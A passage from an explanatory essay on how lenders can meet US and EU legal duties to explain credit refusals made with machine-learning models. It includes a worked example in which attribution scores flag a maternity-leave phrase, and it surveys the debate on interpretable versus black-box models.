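The first method gives debts as the main reason and the second gives income, and both answers are lawful. For a scorecard that only adds up points, the shortfalls equal Shapley values measured against the same group, with the sign reversed. The commentary also allows any method that gives substantially similar results, but it is hard to say what counts as substantially similar for a neural network, which has no separate points for each factor to compare.

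On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, though not necessarily for good, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. They included two circulars on these notices, one on refusals based on complex algorithms (listed in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*) and one on the sample refusal forms (listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The duty itself comes from the regulation and has not changed. The July 2026 edition of the CFPB's manual for its examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), still includes it.

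### One refused application

Suppose that a bank's language model reads each loan application, including a short written statement, and the bank refuses anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is below 60 per cent. One applicant writes, "I was on maternity leave until March. I now work full time." The model puts her chance at 58 per cent. Leave-one-out gives the following scores, in percentage points. (The numbers are invented.)

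| Part of the application | Prediction without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income of 2,600 | 47% | +11 |
| Monthly debt payments of 700 | 64% | −6 |
| "I was on maternity leave until March" | 63% | −5 |
| "I now work full time" | 54% | +4 |

Under the GDPR, these scores would help the bank to tell her which of her data mattered. They leave out the 60 per cent threshold and anything the bank considered outside the text, such as a score from a credit agency. They also don't show what she could have changed. Deleting the line about debts raises the prediction to 64 per cent, but she can't delete her debts. The bank would have to run the model again with, say, payments of 500. If the prediction rose to 61 per cent, the bank could tell her that payments of 500 would have led to approval. The CJEU thought that this kind of statement might be sufficient, but the bank would get it from the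 second run, not from the heat map.

Article 86 would matter if a loan officer saw the 58 per cent and then made the decision. The bank would have to explain what part the prediction played, for example whether the officer checked it or simply followed it. Word scores contain no information about this, or about any other reasons the officer had.

The scores suggest two principal reasons under the US rules, the debts and the maternity leave. The bank could state the first as "monthly debt payments". The second is a serious problem because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to use information about child-bearing to judge whether someone's income may be interrupted. The bank can't solve this by ticking "irregular employment", because the commentary on the sample forms, in the copy at CustomsMobile, says the closest listed reason is not good enough if it is not the factor actually used. For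 instance, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

In this case the heat map helped the bank notice a probable violation. But another attribution method, or the same one with another baseline, might have ranked the maternity leave much lower. A bank that chooses its method after seeing the results could pick the one that gives the most convenient reasons. To prevent this, the bank should choose the method and baseline in advance and test them on its own model.

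### Four uses and what each one needs

The applicant, the loan officer and an auditor might all ask for an explanation of this model, but they won't all need the same evidence.

| Use | What the explanation needs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | Faithfulness to this decision, including all the data and rules involved | Reproduce the decision, then change the stated factors and some others |
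| Learning what would alter it | A change that really reverses the decision | Run the same system with that change |
| Checking an answer against its source | A passage that settles the question | See whether people with the passage accept right answers and reject wrong ones |
| Auditing for a forbidden factor | No important influence left out, over many cases | Change only that factor in many applications, and compare results between groups |

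To contest a refusal, the applicant needs to know what happened in her case, and a method's average faithfulness on a benchmark is only indirect evidence of that. Someone with access to the bank's system should first check that the system gives 58 per cent again for the same application. If the explanation lists debts as the main reason, realistic changes to the debts should change the prediction more than similar changes to factors the explanation omits. When the bank claims trade secrets, an authority or a court may have to arrange this test for her.

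An explanation can be faithful to the refusal without telling the applicant how to get a different result. By the theorem on feature attribution, scores such as SHAP's can't in general establish even whether raising a value would help. The bank can test a proposed change by running the model with it, but advice based on that test may no longer work if the bank retrains the model before she reapplies. US law doesn't require such advice, although its drafters hoped people would learn from refusals "where and how their credit status is deficient", in the words of a 1976 text quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

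Fok and Weld argue that an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help someone check an answer. Suppose the model summarises a loan application for the loan officer and writes that the applicant is on maternity leave. The sentence "I was on maternity leave until March" in the application shows that the summary is wrong. EU law makes a similar distinction. The CJEU treats checking that one's personal data are correct as part of the general right of access to the data, separate from the right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision.

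An audit is the most demanding of the four, because it has to show that something is absent. A low score for "maternity leave" is weak evidence that the model ignores it. If the applicant also mentions her new baby, the two phrases may be redundant, and leave-one-out may score both near zero. A better test takes a thousand applications, replaces every reference to maternity leave with, for example, a period of study, and counts how many decisions change. Even this would miss a model that penalises nine-month employment gaps, which could stand in for maternity leave. An auditor has to compare approval rates and errors between groups to find such effects.

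A difference between groups may not be unlawful. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, so by its interpretation the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers practices that harm one group more without any intent to discriminate. The change took effect on 21 July, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not agree with it. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former CFPB official, called the rule an invitation to discriminate. Lenders still have reason to run both tests. Using a stand-in for a forbidden factor remains a legal risk, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose liability for unequal effects.

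Comparing groups also requires data on who belongs to them, which lenders are often not allowed to collect. The Digital Omnibus eased this problem in the EU by allowing organisations that develop or use AI systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must apply safeguards, such as deleting the data afterwards.

### Should lenders use models that need explaining?

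The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can understand directly. She points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, which would make the original model unnecessary. If a simpler explanation agrees with the model only 90 per cent of the time, a refused applicant can't tell whether hers is among the 10 per cent of cases where they disagree.

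Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful variables. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

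A simple scorecard would make the legal duties easier to meet. The lender could calculate the principal reasons exactly, and anyone could work out what change would have led to approval.

Alex London took the opposite view for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, also from 2019. He argues that careful testing of a system's accuracy matters more than an explanation. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. This argument is strong for a patient who wants the best diagnosis but weaker for a refused borrower, because a model's accuracy over all applicants doesn't help her contest a mistake in her own case.

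Jacovi and Goldberg replied to Rudin more directly, warning that a model's inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it. They cited attention weights as a mechanism people had trusted too early. The warning matters less for a ten-factor scorecard than for an interpretable language model such as Steerling-8B, whose word scores still need testing.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy also has little bearing on the applicant's written statement, since there is no obvious scorecard for free text. As a compromise, a language model could extract a few defined facts, such as her current job and start date, and a scorecard could make the decision. The applicant could check those facts against what she wrote, and the bank could exclude maternity leave from the list. The bank would lose any other information in the statement. It would also have to keep the extracted facts concrete, because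 if the model rated something vague like "stability of employment", the maternity leave could still lower her score.
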